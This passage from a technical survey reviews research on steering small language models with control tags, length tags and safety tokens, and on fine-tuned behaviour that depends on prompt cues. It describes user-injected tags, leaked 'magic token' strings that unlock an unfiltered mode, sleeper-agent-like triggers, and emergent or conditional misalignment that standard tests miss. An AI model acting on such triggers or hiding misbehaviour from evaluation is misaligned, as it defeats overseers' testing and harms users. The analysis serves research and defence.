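In subjects that each made up less than 5% of the training data, such as law and medicine, the gain was 9.1 percentage points. This figure probably rests on few questions, because the paper reports the same 5.7-point gain for the whole test and for the common subjects alone, which is possible only if rare subjects make up at most about 3% of the test. The programming results separately support the idea that markers help most with rare material. Relative to the baseline, the pass rate rose by up to 14.1% for repairing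 code, which was rare in training, and by up to 3.2% for writing new code, which was common.

The test most relevant to the provider's language rule used prompts such as "Respond in French". A reply passed only if every line was in the requested language. The researchers added markers to these prompts but left out the language marker, because the prompt already named the language. Averaged over 14 languages, the pass rate rose from 68.6% to about 79%. For German it rose from 71.9% to 84.4%, so roughly one reply in six still had a line in the wrong language. For Turkish it fell from 84.7% to 78.6%.

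D'souza and colleagues moved the model's win rate against the baseline from 48.2% to 56.5% by changing the values of the quality markers. The wins were judged by the same model that scored the training data for quality, so the result shows that the marker controls that score, but it is weaker evidence of what people would prefer.

### The length test

The clearest comparison between inferred and set tags uses a benchmark from *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024). Each of its 802 prompts begins with a sentence such as "Answer the following instruction using 199 words or less." The limit is the length of the shortest answer that any of three strong models gave to the original question. A program counts the words and ignores punctuation.

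D’souza and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Written limit in prompt | Who supplies the length tag | Answers over the limit | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | yes | nobody | 36.58% | 14.36% |
| Marker model | yes | the model itself | 24.74% | 19.48% |
| Marker model | no | the researchers | 1.25% | 21.22% |
| Marker model | yes | a larger model, Command A | 0.75% | 21.85% |

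The two rates are easy to confuse because the paper's abstract uses 1.25% and its introduction mentions only 0.75%. For the 1.25%, the researchers deleted the sentence with the limit and put the number in a length tag. For the 0.75%, they kept the sentence, and Command A added the length tag based on the prompt, along with others such as subject and task. The rates correspond to about ten and six of the 802 prompts, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

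All three marker-model rows use the same weights, so the drop in violations from 24.74% to about 1% comes from the input. In the 1.25% condition, the tag replaces the written instruction, so the drop might conceivably come from removing an instruction that was getting in the way. The Command A condition makes this unlikely, because its prompt kept the written limit and only added tags, and the violations still disappeared.

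The model probably did so much worse with its own tag because it wrote too high a number. The results don't rule out that it wrote a suitable number and then exceeded it, but it rarely exceeded a number that it was given. The training data also support the first explanation. According to D'souza and colleagues, no training prompt contained a written length limit, and the length tag only recorded how long the answer was. The model could therefore learn how long answers to a certain kind of question usually are, but it had no examples showing that "199 words or less" should become a tag of 199.

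The set tag also left a small margin. It gives the length in tokens as the language-processing program spaCy divides them, including punctuation marks, while the benchmark counts only words. If one token in ten is punctuation, an answer of exactly 199 tokens has about 179 words, and it could run some 20 tokens over its tag and still pass. So the 1.25% shows that the model reliably stays under a limit, which is easier than hitting an exact length.

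The researchers also set a subject tag alongside the length tag, which raised the win rate from 21.22% to 24.72% and the violation rate from 1.25% to 1.87%. The increase in violations is only about five prompts, so the two tags hardly interfered with each other, if at all.

### Something has to turn the request into a tag

If the provider wants every reply under eighty words, its software can add the same length tag to every prompt. The provider knows the rule in advance, so no program has to infer it. But when a customer asks for two sentences, or for "the short version", a program called a router has to recognise the request and translate it into a tag. How well the model follows such requests depends on the router's accuracy.

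Suppose the router finds nine requests in ten, and the model performs on the missed ones as it did with inferred tags. The overall violation rate is then

$$0.9 \times 1.25\% + 0.1 \times 24.74\% \approx 3.6\%$$

so the missed tenth causes about two thirds of the violations. A router that reads the wrong number may do more damage, since the model will usually obey it.

Command A's task in the test was easy because every prompt stated its limit in the same sentence, and Command A's instructions included a worked example with nearly the same wording. A few lines of code could have extracted the number. The 0.75% therefore shows how the model performs with correct tags, but it is little evidence of how often Command A would find a limit that customers phrased in their own words. Using Command A also added a call to a larger model for each prompt, which would cancel much of the saving from using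 a small one.

Software can also use inferred tags. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a model trained with a special token scattered through unsafe passages. At runtime, a search program steers away from continuations where the model is likely to produce that token. D'souza and colleagues' model writes its marker list before the answer, so the provider's software could in principle check the list and correct the length before the reply begins, though they did not test this.

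### Training on written limits

A model can also learn to obey a length limit from a written instruction, without tags or an outside component. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs of answers to the same question, in which people had preferred one to the other, and added a length limit to the prompt. If the limit fell between the two lengths and the preferred answer was the longer one, they swapped the labels so that the model learned to favour the shorter answer. The 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3 broke the limit on 58.1% of the benchmark's prompts after ordinary preference training, and on 6.1% after training with the added limits.

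This makes D'souza and colleagues' baseline look weak. Its 36.58% comes from a model with no training on written limits, whereas Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B had a rate of only 7.0%, which Yuan and colleagues' training lowered to 3.1%. The set tag still gives the lowest rate, but training the model to follow the written instruction could probably close much of the gap between 25% and 1%.

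The training also generalised to unfamiliar word limits. Most limits in training were between 50 and 300 words. When Yuan and colleagues cut the test limits to as little as a tenth of their original size, a 70-billion-parameter model trained this way still broke fewer than 10% of them, while one with ordinary preference training came close to breaking them all.

But Yuan and colleagues stated the limit in one fixed sentence in both training and testing, so the sentence was almost a tag itself. They leave other phrasings to future work. Evidence from a larger model suggests that the wording matters. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model often wrote too much when the instructions changed. Of 253 overlong answers to requests for a long description, 232 would have met both the word range and the sentence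 count if they had stopped at the end of an earlier sentence. A program that stopped the model at such points recovered much of the loss, though the answers then left out a few more of the important facts.

Models seem to need outside help to hit an exact length, even with clear instructions. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to estimate the length of their own summaries, and the estimates got worse as the summaries got longer. The researchers then had a program insert a running count of the text's length after each sentence, without training the models further. For biographies with a target of 100 to 400 words, Qwen3-8B came within ten words of the target 74% of the time with the counter and 9% without it.

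### Who else can write the tag

An inferred tag depends on everything in the prompt, including text from strangers. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, express this with a simple formula. Write $h$ for the text so far, $w$ for the next token and $a$ for a property of the text, such as its source or tone. A model that has to infer $a$ averages over its possible values, weighting each by how likely it seems:

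$$P(w \mid h) = \sum_a P(a \mid h)\, P(w \mid h, a)$$

The weight $P(a \mid h)$ is the model's estimate of the probability of $a$, and whoever writes the earlier text can shift it. If the provider's software sets $a$, this estimate is no longer needed and only $P(w \mid h, a)$ remains.

The customer's words remain in $h$ and can still lead the model to produce text that doesn't match the tag. Korbak and colleagues tested this by having another model search for prompts that would make their models produce offensive text, even with the "good" token set. Toxicity scores kept rising over ten rounds, with no clear sign of levelling off, but the conditionally trained model's scores were still far lower than the standard model's.

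Customers could influence the markers more directly in D'souza and colleagues' design, because the markers are ordinary text that the model reads in the same stream as the user's message. A customer who learned the format could type a length tag of 2,000, leaving the model with two conflicting tags. D'souza and colleagues did not test this case, so a provider using such markers should delete anything resembling one from incoming messages.

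Castillo and colleagues instead moved the tags out of the text. Their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, receives control signals through a separate encoder. The part of the model that writes the text can read the encoder's output, but nothing in the text can change that output. In their tests, the model was about as easy to steer as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and much harder to divert with hostile prompts. However, they included this channel from the start of pretraining, while tags that a provider adds by fine-tuning an existing model normally share a text stream with the customer's input.

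## Safety control tokens switched on together at runtime

An internet provider may need different safety rules for different accounts, such as blocking questions about alcohol and betting for a child but not for an adult. *MOSAIC* describes a way to do this with one small model and a separate control token for each topic. Peng and colleagues trained the tokens in combination and also measured the effect of training each one alone.

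### Learned vectors in front of a fixed model

A language model starts by converting each token of text into a vector, which has 3,072 numbers in Llama 3.2 3B. Peng and colleagues left all the model's weights unchanged and learned a few extra vectors for each safety category. These vectors, which they call control tokens, don't correspond to any word. To block alcohol and betting, software puts the vectors for both categories in front of the customer's message. Without these vectors, the model is exactly the original. Five vectors per category contain about 15,400 trained numbers, while the adapter they trained for comparison has 18.4 million.

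Each training example has a request $x$, a set $S$ of active categories, and a label for whether the model should refuse. If the request belongs to an active category, the target is a fixed refusal text $u$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(u_i \mid \mathbf{z}_S, x, u_{<i})$$

where $\mathbf{z}_S$ stands for the vectors of all the categories in $S$. Training adjusts only these vectors.

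On its own, this loss could produce vectors that trigger a refusal whatever the customer asks. Half of the training examples are therefore requests that the model should answer, and they have a different loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p^{\text{ctrl}}(\cdot \mid \mathbf{z}_S, x)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss on a normal answer. The second compares the model's next-token probabilities without the control tokens, $p^{\text{base}}$, to those with them, $p^{\text{ctrl}}$. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the vocabulary, the KL divergence is

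$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Suppose the original model begins its answer to a gardening question with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time, and the control tokens shift this to 50% each. The divergence is about 0.37, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. Unlike the ordinary loss, which depends only on the probability of the one token in the training answer, this term depends on the probability of every token.

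Peng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1. When they varied it between 0.4 and 1.6, the model still refused nearly all the requests it should have, but over-refusal was lowest between 0.8 and 1.2.

### Covering 31 combinations

Five categories allow 31 combinations: 5 with one category active, 10 with two, 10 with three, 5 with four and 1 with all five. Each new category roughly doubles the total, so giving every combination the same amount of training data soon requires a large dataset.

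Peng and colleagues instead limited the data for each number of active categories. The five single categories have 100 refusal examples each, or 500 in total. The ten pairs also share 500, or 50 each. With ten categories, there would be 1,023 combinations. Under the same rule, the 252 combinations of five categories would share 1,000 refusal examples, or about four each. This keeps the amount of data manageable but leaves few examples for many combinations. The paper tests only five categories.

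### Results on five topics

The categories were addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, topics that a service might restrict for children. Peng and colleagues used a language model to generate requests, then filtered and reviewed them until they had 500 per category. They added 500 unrelated requests, for a total of 3,000, and kept 600 of these for testing. The paper's introduction gives a total of 1,500, but the detailed description adds up to 3,000. They also checked that mainstream models answer these requests by default, so any refusal in the test should come from the added rule.

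The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B. The first number in each cell is the percentage of requests in active categories that the model refused, and the second is the percentage of other requests it refused by mistake. ORPO trains an adapter on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Active categories | Prompting | ORPO | Ordinary fine-tuning | MOSAIC, five tokens per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
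| One | 61.7 / 12.3 | 74.3 / 29.4 | 99.1 / 10.3 | 99.6 / 8.4 |
| Two | 51.3 / 10.9 | 78.1 / 31.4 | 98.8 / 7.4 | 99.3 / 3.3 |
| Three | 48.8 / 13.5 | 75.1 / 28.7 | 99.1 / 5.4 | 99.8 / 3.3 |
| Four | 41.9 / 12.3 | 72.9 / 29.1 | 98.9 / 5.2 | 99.9 / 2.9 |

Prompting got worse as the system prompt described more forbidden topics, much as Harada and colleagues found for writing instructions. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting also fell from 76.7% correct refusals with one category to 44.5% with four, while MOSAIC went from 99.8% to 100%.

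The ordinary fine-tuned model refused almost as reliably as MOSAIC. The gap of half a percentage point is only two or three requests in 500, so MOSAIC's main advantages are that it over-refuses less and trains very few weights. However, the paper doesn't explain how the fine-tuned model received the list of active categories. If each combination of categories had its own adapter, the fine-tuned model's 98.9% refusal rate doesn't show whether one fine-tuned model can switch between rules.

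Under its published instructions, GPT-5 judged only whether a response satisfactorily answered the request. An evasive or garbled reply to a betting question could therefore count as a correct refusal. This probably matters little for MOSAIC, which learned to produce a fixed refusal text, but it would make the prompted model look better than it was.

MOSAIC's over-refusal fell from 8.4% to 2.9% as more categories became active. Peng and colleagues suggest that training on larger combinations helps the model distinguish what to refuse from what to answer. Part of the drop may come from the test, because activating more categories leaves fewer sensitive topics that the model should still answer questions about. Four such topics remain when only alcohol is active, but only one remains when four categories are active. The prompted model's over-refusal did not improve under the same change, although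 its longer list of forbidden topics may have cancelled the benefit.

### What happens when tokens are trained separately

Peng and colleagues also ran an ablation on the 8-billion-parameter model, removing parts of the method to see what each contributed. When they trained each category's tokens separately and then switched several categories on together, the model failed to refuse many of the requests it should have blocked. Keeping the KL term reduced over-refusal but did not fix these missed refusals, so it was the training on combinations that made the tokens work together.

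The paper reports that the gap between the separately trained tokens and the full method grows with the number of active categories, and gives the numbers as "around 50% for 2-order and 33% for 3-order". These make sense as refusal rates, since a gap that went from 50% to 33% would be shrinking. The full method refuses nearly everything in the active categories, so the separately trained tokens would be about 50 points behind with two categories and 67 points behind with three.

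The researchers' explanation is that one category's tokens dominate and suppress the others. Suppose an account blocks alcohol and betting, and the test has equal numbers of requests about each. If the alcohol tokens dominate completely, the model refuses every alcohol request and answers every betting request, so it refuses half of the total. More generally, if $r$ categories are active, the model refuses a share $a$ of requests in the dominant category and a share $b$ in each of the others, the overall refusal rate is

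$$\frac{a + (r-1)\,b}{r}$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, this is $1/r$, or 50% for two categories, 33% for three and 25% for four. Setting $b$ near zero is reasonable because the researchers chose requests that models answer by default.

The match is suggestive, but two rounded numbers can't rule out other explanations. Two tokens that each worked half the time would also give 50%. Separate refusal rates for each category would settle the question, and a provider should measure them anyway. Testing one switch at a time would miss the failure, because each set of tokens works when active alone.

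Conflicting training examples may contribute. If the examples for the alcohol tokens included betting questions that the model should answer, those tokens were trained to preserve answers that the betting tokens were trained to block. Joint training resolves the conflict by showing the model what to do when both are active.

In *An Extensible Plug-and-Play Method for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) had already found similar interference between learned vectors. To measure it, they compared a model's internal activations under vectors trained separately with those under vectors trained together. For vectors inserted at every layer, they showed that the interference has a lower bound that grows with the size of each vector's effect, and in their measurements it accumulated from layer to layer. On restaurant reviews, these vectors produced the right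 sentiment 84.8% of the time when used alone, but 47.5% when combined with topic vectors. Limiting each vector's strength with a learned gate raised sentiment accuracy in combination to 84.8%.

### Combinations that training left out

MOSAIC trains on combinations of all its categories, and its test requests come from the same process as its training requests. The results show that the tokens work together on new requests about five topics when training has covered the combinations, but not whether they would work in combinations absent from training.

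In the paper's closest test of switching tokens on together, Peng and colleagues started with two categories, then learned tokens for one or two more while keeping the old tokens fixed. In the 3-billion-parameter model, correct refusals stayed above 99%, and over-refusal rose from 3.3% to at most 4.2%. A provider could therefore add a category without retraining the existing tokens.

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) did hold combinations out of training in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, though for format, length and language rather than safety. They first learned a separate vector for each of 15 behaviours, such as answering in French or in capital letters. They then fixed these vectors and learned one more, which goes between two behaviours to join them. They trained this joining vector on pairs drawn from 11 of the behaviours, leaving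 out German, title case, three-sentence answers and answers of 70 to 90 words.

The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers that satisfied every requested behaviour. "Familiar" behaviours are the 11 used to train the joining vector, and the other columns include at least one behaviour that was not used to train it.

| Method | Two familiar | Two, with unfamiliar | Three familiar | Three, with unfamiliar |
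|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate vectors side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Separate vectors with joining vector | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Joining vector and written instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

The joining vector was trained only on pairs of behaviours, so its score of 83.1% on three familiar behaviours is good evidence that it learned something general about combining them. It scored lower with unfamiliar behaviours, partly because those tasks were harder. Title case, for example, clashes with German's rules for capital letters. Written instructions, which need no joining vector, also scored lower on unfamiliar pairs, with a drop of 19 points compared with 14 for the joining vector.

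Without the joining vector, changing the order of the vectors moved accuracy by an average of 25 points for pairs and 56 points for triples. The joining vector cut this to 5 and 26 points. The separate vectors still did much better than MOSAIC's separately trained tokens, perhaps because language and length affect different features of an answer, while two safety categories both affect the decision to refuse. Smaller models had more trouble. With the joining vector, Llama 3.2 3B satisfied all the behaviours in 69.3% of answers for pairs with unfamiliar behaviours, and 33.9% for triples.

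In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow written safety rules describing what a particular service allows. They then tested it on rules involving weapons, drugs and sexual content, whole risk categories that they had left out of training. Their score averages the helpfulness of each answer, from 0 to 1, and counts it as negative if the answer breaks the rules. The score fell from 0.408 on familiar rules to 0.293 on unfamiliar ones. The same model without this training, prompted with five examples, scored 0.217 and 0.141.

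The training therefore carried over to new risks. However, on the unfamiliar descriptions, 8.0% of the fine-tuned model's answers were helpful but broke the rules, compared with 3.0% for the prompted model, which gave fewer helpful answers overall.

### Several safety modes in one set of weights

Si, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (AAAI 2026), fine-tuned Qwen3-8B's weights so that ordinary text switches the model between three modes. One gives safe, constructive answers, one refuses, and one answers without safety limits so that internal testers can look for weaknesses.

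The original model wrote an answer in each of the three styles for about 11,000 risky English prompts. The researchers then trained on all three answers to each prompt, pairing each answer with its own random eight-character string, called a magic token, in the system prompt (the operator's instructions that precede a conversation). Because the risky prompt is the same each time, only the magic token indicates which answer to give. This avoids the problem in the review benchmarks, where a model could sometimes ignore an attribute's code and predict that attribute from another.

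With the constructive string, the model gave constructive answers 95.8% of the time and unsafe ones 0.6% of the time. With the refusal string, it refused 88.6% of the time, and the rest of its answers were safe, to the precision reported. The unfiltered string worked only 67.8% of the time, partly because one of the five test sets included harmless questions.

The constructive mode also scored about as well as a more elaborate two-stage process of fine-tuning and preference training. On a scale where an unsafe answer scores 0, a refusal 50 and a safe, constructive answer 100, the constructive mode averaged 97.55, the two-stage process 97.58 and the original Qwen3-8B 78.29. The researchers scored the answers with their own classifier, which was right on 97.5% of the 2,540 answers they checked by hand.

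A second version of the model combined a mode string with a tag for American or Chinese policy. It averaged 97.45 in English and 95.13 in Chinese, but these scores are weak evidence that the policy tag has any effect. Training paired the American policy with English prompts and the Chinese policy with Chinese prompts, so the language of the prompt already indicated the policy. A harder test would pair the American tag with a question in Chinese.

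Only one of these modes is active at a time, and it applies to every topic. A medical service, however, might want to discuss drugs but refuse questions about weapons. In *Beyond Static Alignment*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the same base model to write a risk label and choose an action before answering. The model first checks a fixed global policy that covers risks such as violent extremism. It applies the service's own rules from the prompt only if it finds no such risk. Those rules can set whether it answers, redirects or refuses for each label.

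The researchers call the global policy non-overridable, but it depends entirely on training. The training examples included prompts that tried to permit a globally forbidden risk, and the correct action was to refuse. On public safety benchmarks, 95.9% of the model's answers were safe under the global policy alone. That average is high, but the policy is not a hard constraint.

### Who may set a safety tag

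MOSAIC needs a program to choose the active categories. This can be simpler than the routing for length limits, because the program may not have to interpret the customer's message. It can look up the customer's age and country, and leave the model to recognise a question about betting. But if the account data is wrong, the program can choose the wrong categories. If 5% of children have accounts that list them as adults, the model will answer roughly 5% of children's forbidden questions, about fifty times the 0.1% that the tokens missed in the test with four categories.

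The operator has to control this choice, because the people a restriction applies to are often the ones who want to remove it. A child who could switch off the betting category would have no betting restriction. Customers can still have a say if they are allowed only to add restrictions. The active set is then

$$S = S_{\text{operator}} \cup S_{\text{customer}}$$

so a customer can add "horror" but cannot remove "betting". This is safe only if the tokens have been trained together. With separately trained tokens, the extra "horror" tokens might suppress the "betting" tokens.

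The risk is greater when one of the modes removes safety limits. If someone removes MOSAIC's tokens, the model goes back to its normal behaviour and keeps whatever safety training it already had. With Si and colleagues' model, someone who obtains the string for the unfiltered mode gets answers that the original model might have refused. Si and colleagues add the strings on the server, never show them to users, and leave preventing misuse to future work.

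Guessing a random string of eight letters and digits is impractical, but an employee or a badly protected log could reveal it. The provider could then filter the string from incoming messages, but removing its effect from the model would take more training. A customer-facing model is safer if it never learns an unfiltered mode, even though testers then need a second model.

Si and colleagues discuss their method's resemblance to "sleeper agents", models that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 to behave well until a hidden signal triggered harmful behaviour. They say their strings are explicit instructions for use in secure systems that others can audit. The two methods therefore differ in how people manage the trigger, but in both a short piece of text turns on harmful behaviour stored in the weights.

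They also tested what happens without the correct string. The version with policy tags averaged 90.83 in English with a random string and 93.97 with no system prompt, which they describe as a safe fallback. But an average of 90.83 could mean that 18% of answers were refusals or that 9% were unsafe, and a provider would need to know which.

Zhang and colleagues propose a procedure for services that need looser rules, such as a games company that writes violent scenes. An authorised person at the company submits a description of what to allow, and the model's provider reviews it and changes it if necessary. The company's users can then access only a version with that description already in place, not the adjustable model itself.

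Controlling the token still doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama 3 8B to begin each answer with a "refuse" or "respond" token. The operator can make the model more or less cautious, without retraining it, by setting how probable the "refuse" token must be before the software inserts it. In a test with normal sampling, the model refused after 1,019 of 1,048 "refuse" tokens and answered after 277 of 323 "respond" tokens. In many of the mismatches after "refuse", the model gave a disclaimer, such as that it has no personal opinions, and then answered the question.

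## Fine-tuned behaviour that depends on the surrounding prompt

Developers add control tags and safety tokens to the training data deliberately, but the data may also contain cues that nobody chose. Conversations are formatted for a chat model with a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where each message begins and ends. Some templates insert a default system prompt when the developer doesn't provide one. If the internet provider fine-tunes its model on 20,000 conversations without writing a system prompt, the same default prompt may appear at the start of every conversation.

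As with held-out combinations, the training loss doesn't show how the model will behave outside the training conditions. The loss can be the same for a model that always avoids legal advice and for one that avoids it only after the default sentence in the system prompt. If the provider rewords that prompt, for example to give the assistant a name, the model's behaviour might change even though its weights haven't. A missing control tag causes the same uncertainty, but a developer who uses tags at least knows they exist.

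### Training and testing under different templates

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, measured this dependence in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They fine-tuned it on school maths problems, with or without a system prompt that tells the model to be safe, and tested each version with and without that prompt. The last column of the table gives the percentage of 400 harmful requests for which GPT-4 gave the model's response the worst harmfulness score. Results for the fine-tuned models are averages over three training runs.

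| Training | Testing | Maths problems solved | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | No safety prompt | 20.3 | 2.8 |
| No fine-tuning | Safety prompt | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| No safety prompt | No safety prompt | 33.4 | 11.0 |
| No safety prompt | Safety prompt | 30.0 | 1.1 |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 33.5 | 18.1 |
| Safety prompt | No safety prompt | 31.6 | 6.8 |

Both fine-tuned versions were most harmful under the prompt they were trained with. The version trained with the safety prompt was therefore less safe with that prompt than without it. Almost all of the maths skill carried over to the other prompt, but much of the damage to safety did not.

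Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one at runtime. This also helped in a harder test that mixed 100 harmful requests into maths problems. The original model complied with nearly none of the harmful requests. After fine-tuning it often complied, even when the training data included examples of refusals, but adding the safety prompt only at runtime lowered the compliance rate considerably.

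### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The maths problems were harmless, but training on harmful examples can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025, after they fine-tuned models to write insecure code and some of the models began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice.

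The effect was weak in the open models they tried. The clearest case, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got a much stronger effect by fine-tuning on ordinary questions with harmful answers. They made three datasets, of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and asked the fine-tuned models eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. GPT-4o scored each answer for alignment and coherence on scales up to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Qwen models with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to about 40% of the time and incoherent ones less than 1% of the time.

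Small models also show the effect. Turner and colleagues found it in all nine models they tested, which ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with all three datasets. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave up to 9% misaligned answers while staying coherent 95% of the time. The rate of misaligned answers tended to rise weakly with model size, and Gemma models were harder to misalign than Qwen or Llama models.

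A very small change to the weights was enough. In a rank-1 adapter, the matrices $B$ and $A$ shrink to a single column $b$ and a single row $a$, so for an input $h$ the adapter adds

$$\Delta = b\,(a \cdot h)$$

to the output of the layer. The addition always points along $b$, and only its strength and sign depend on the input. One such adapter, in the middle of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, produced 9.5% misaligned answers with the sports data, 16% with the medical data and 21.5% with the financial data.

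The breadth of this misbehaviour is open to dispute, because both the eight test questions and the training data resemble requests for advice. Turner and colleagues note that 90% of the misaligned answers from the sports model had nothing to do with sport. But Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that similarity to the training data matters a great deal. They took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured how far each prompt's activations in the original model lay from the average for the training prompts. The further a prompt was from that average, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over 12 pairings of model and dataset, where −1 would mean a perfectly reversed order.

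That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time before correlating them, and reported the layer with the best result. Their models, at 14 to 32 billion parameters, were also larger than most small language models. Still, the models showed almost no such correlation before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning produced it.

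Li and colleagues also rewrote training examples from advice into code, and from code into advice, while keeping the content. Misalignment fell by about half on average. It fell with both kinds of rewrite, even though turning code into advice should make the data more like the test questions. The format clearly matters, but similarity between the training data and the test questions doesn't alone explain how.

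### Misalignment that standard tests miss

If misbehaviour is strongest near the training data, a test far from that data can miss it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that common repairs make tests more likely to miss misbehaviour in this way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. On the eight standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3%.

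In another test, the researchers trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. The rate with the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without that prompt. These are large commercial models, and the researchers planted the harmful data deliberately. An experiment in August 2026 accidentally produced a milder version of the same effect in a 7-billion-parameter model.

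### The identity sentence in Qwen's template

To get a well-behaved comparison model, the experimenter trained a rank-32 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 of the harmless conversations that Dubiński and colleagues had used. The experimenter supplied no system prompt, so Qwen's template added its default to every example: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant."

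The fine-tuned model turned out to be less aligned than the original. After trying various system prompts, the experimenter traced much of the problem to the first of the two default sentences. The main test used 26 questions and compared the full default prompt with the second sentence alone:

| Model | Answers per question | Misaligned with identity sentence | Misaligned without |
|---|---|---|---|
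| Original | 25 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Fine-tuned, run 1 | 50 | 4.99% | 2.08% |
| Fine-tuned, run 2 | 25 | 5.20% | 1.05% |
| Fine-tuned, run 3 | 25 | 5.36% | 1.68% |

The percentages average the separate rates for the 26 questions and exclude incoherent answers. In run 1, the raw counts were 46 misaligned answers out of 1,084 with the sentence and 24 out of 1,257 without it. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between those two rates would be about 0.9 to 3.8 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because answers to the same question tend to be similar. Each of the original model's zeros comes from 650 answers, so it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%.

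The effect also depended on the questions. The sentence made almost no difference (0.04 points on average) on the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment. The effect came from 18 questions the experimenter wrote about practical decisions, and three of them accounted for nearly half of it. One of the 18 asked whether to borrow on a credit card to buy more of a falling stock. With the sentence present, the fine-tuned model once advised borrowing if the stock already made up most of the customer's portfolio.

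The sentence also made the model less coherent. In run 1, 97% of answers passed the coherence test without it and 83% with it. Including incoherent answers in the total shrinks the gap in misalignment from 2.9 points to 1.7. But the loss of coherence is also a sign that the sentence had gained an effect, since it had no effect on the original model. The evidence that the behaviour depends on the prompt is therefore fairly good, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

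The experiment doesn't establish why harmless data caused any misalignment. The conversations' final replies came from GPT-4.1, but some earlier turns came from an older dataset that contains harmful replies. The fine-tuning may also have undone some of Qwen's original safety training. The experiment also doesn't show which feature of the sentence mattered, because the experimenter did not try another company's name or an unrelated sentence of the same length.

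Fine-tuning might store a behaviour in how the model processes the template's own tokens, which are the same in every training example. The model caches activations for these tokens, and later tokens draw on that cache, so the behaviour would carry over into any conversation that uses the template. An experimenter could test this by replacing the cached activations at those tokens with those from the model before fine-tuning, while leaving the text unchanged. If the behaviour weakened, at least part of it would depend on the template's tokens, and penalising changes to their activations during training might help to prevent it.

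This conjecture is consistent with the Qwen result and could help explain why narrow training affects unrelated subjects. If it is correct, a developer who tests only under the usual template never sees how the model behaves without the cue.

### Using a prompt to contain a behaviour

Developers can also exploit this dependence. In inoculation prompting, they train the model with an added instruction to behave in the way they don't want, then remove the instruction when the model goes into use. In an example from the AI company Anthropic, a model learns from programs written to cheat on tests, and each training prompt includes an added instruction that encourages cheating.

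*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers teaches both habits. When training used the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English, but still often in capitals. This happened with both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

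Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The loss function supports this. Training pushes the correct token's score up in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. If the model gives a Spanish opening word a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98, but if the instruction has already raised that probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05. The capitals remain unexpected, so the push to learn them stays large.

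An inoculation prompt might instead work because the same text is present throughout training and absent in use, which could weaken everything the model learned, whatever the prompt says. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization. They tested for it in seven set-ups, some taken from Tan and colleagues' work, by replacing the inoculation prompt with irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. In most set-ups, at least some of these sentences also suppressed trained behaviour.

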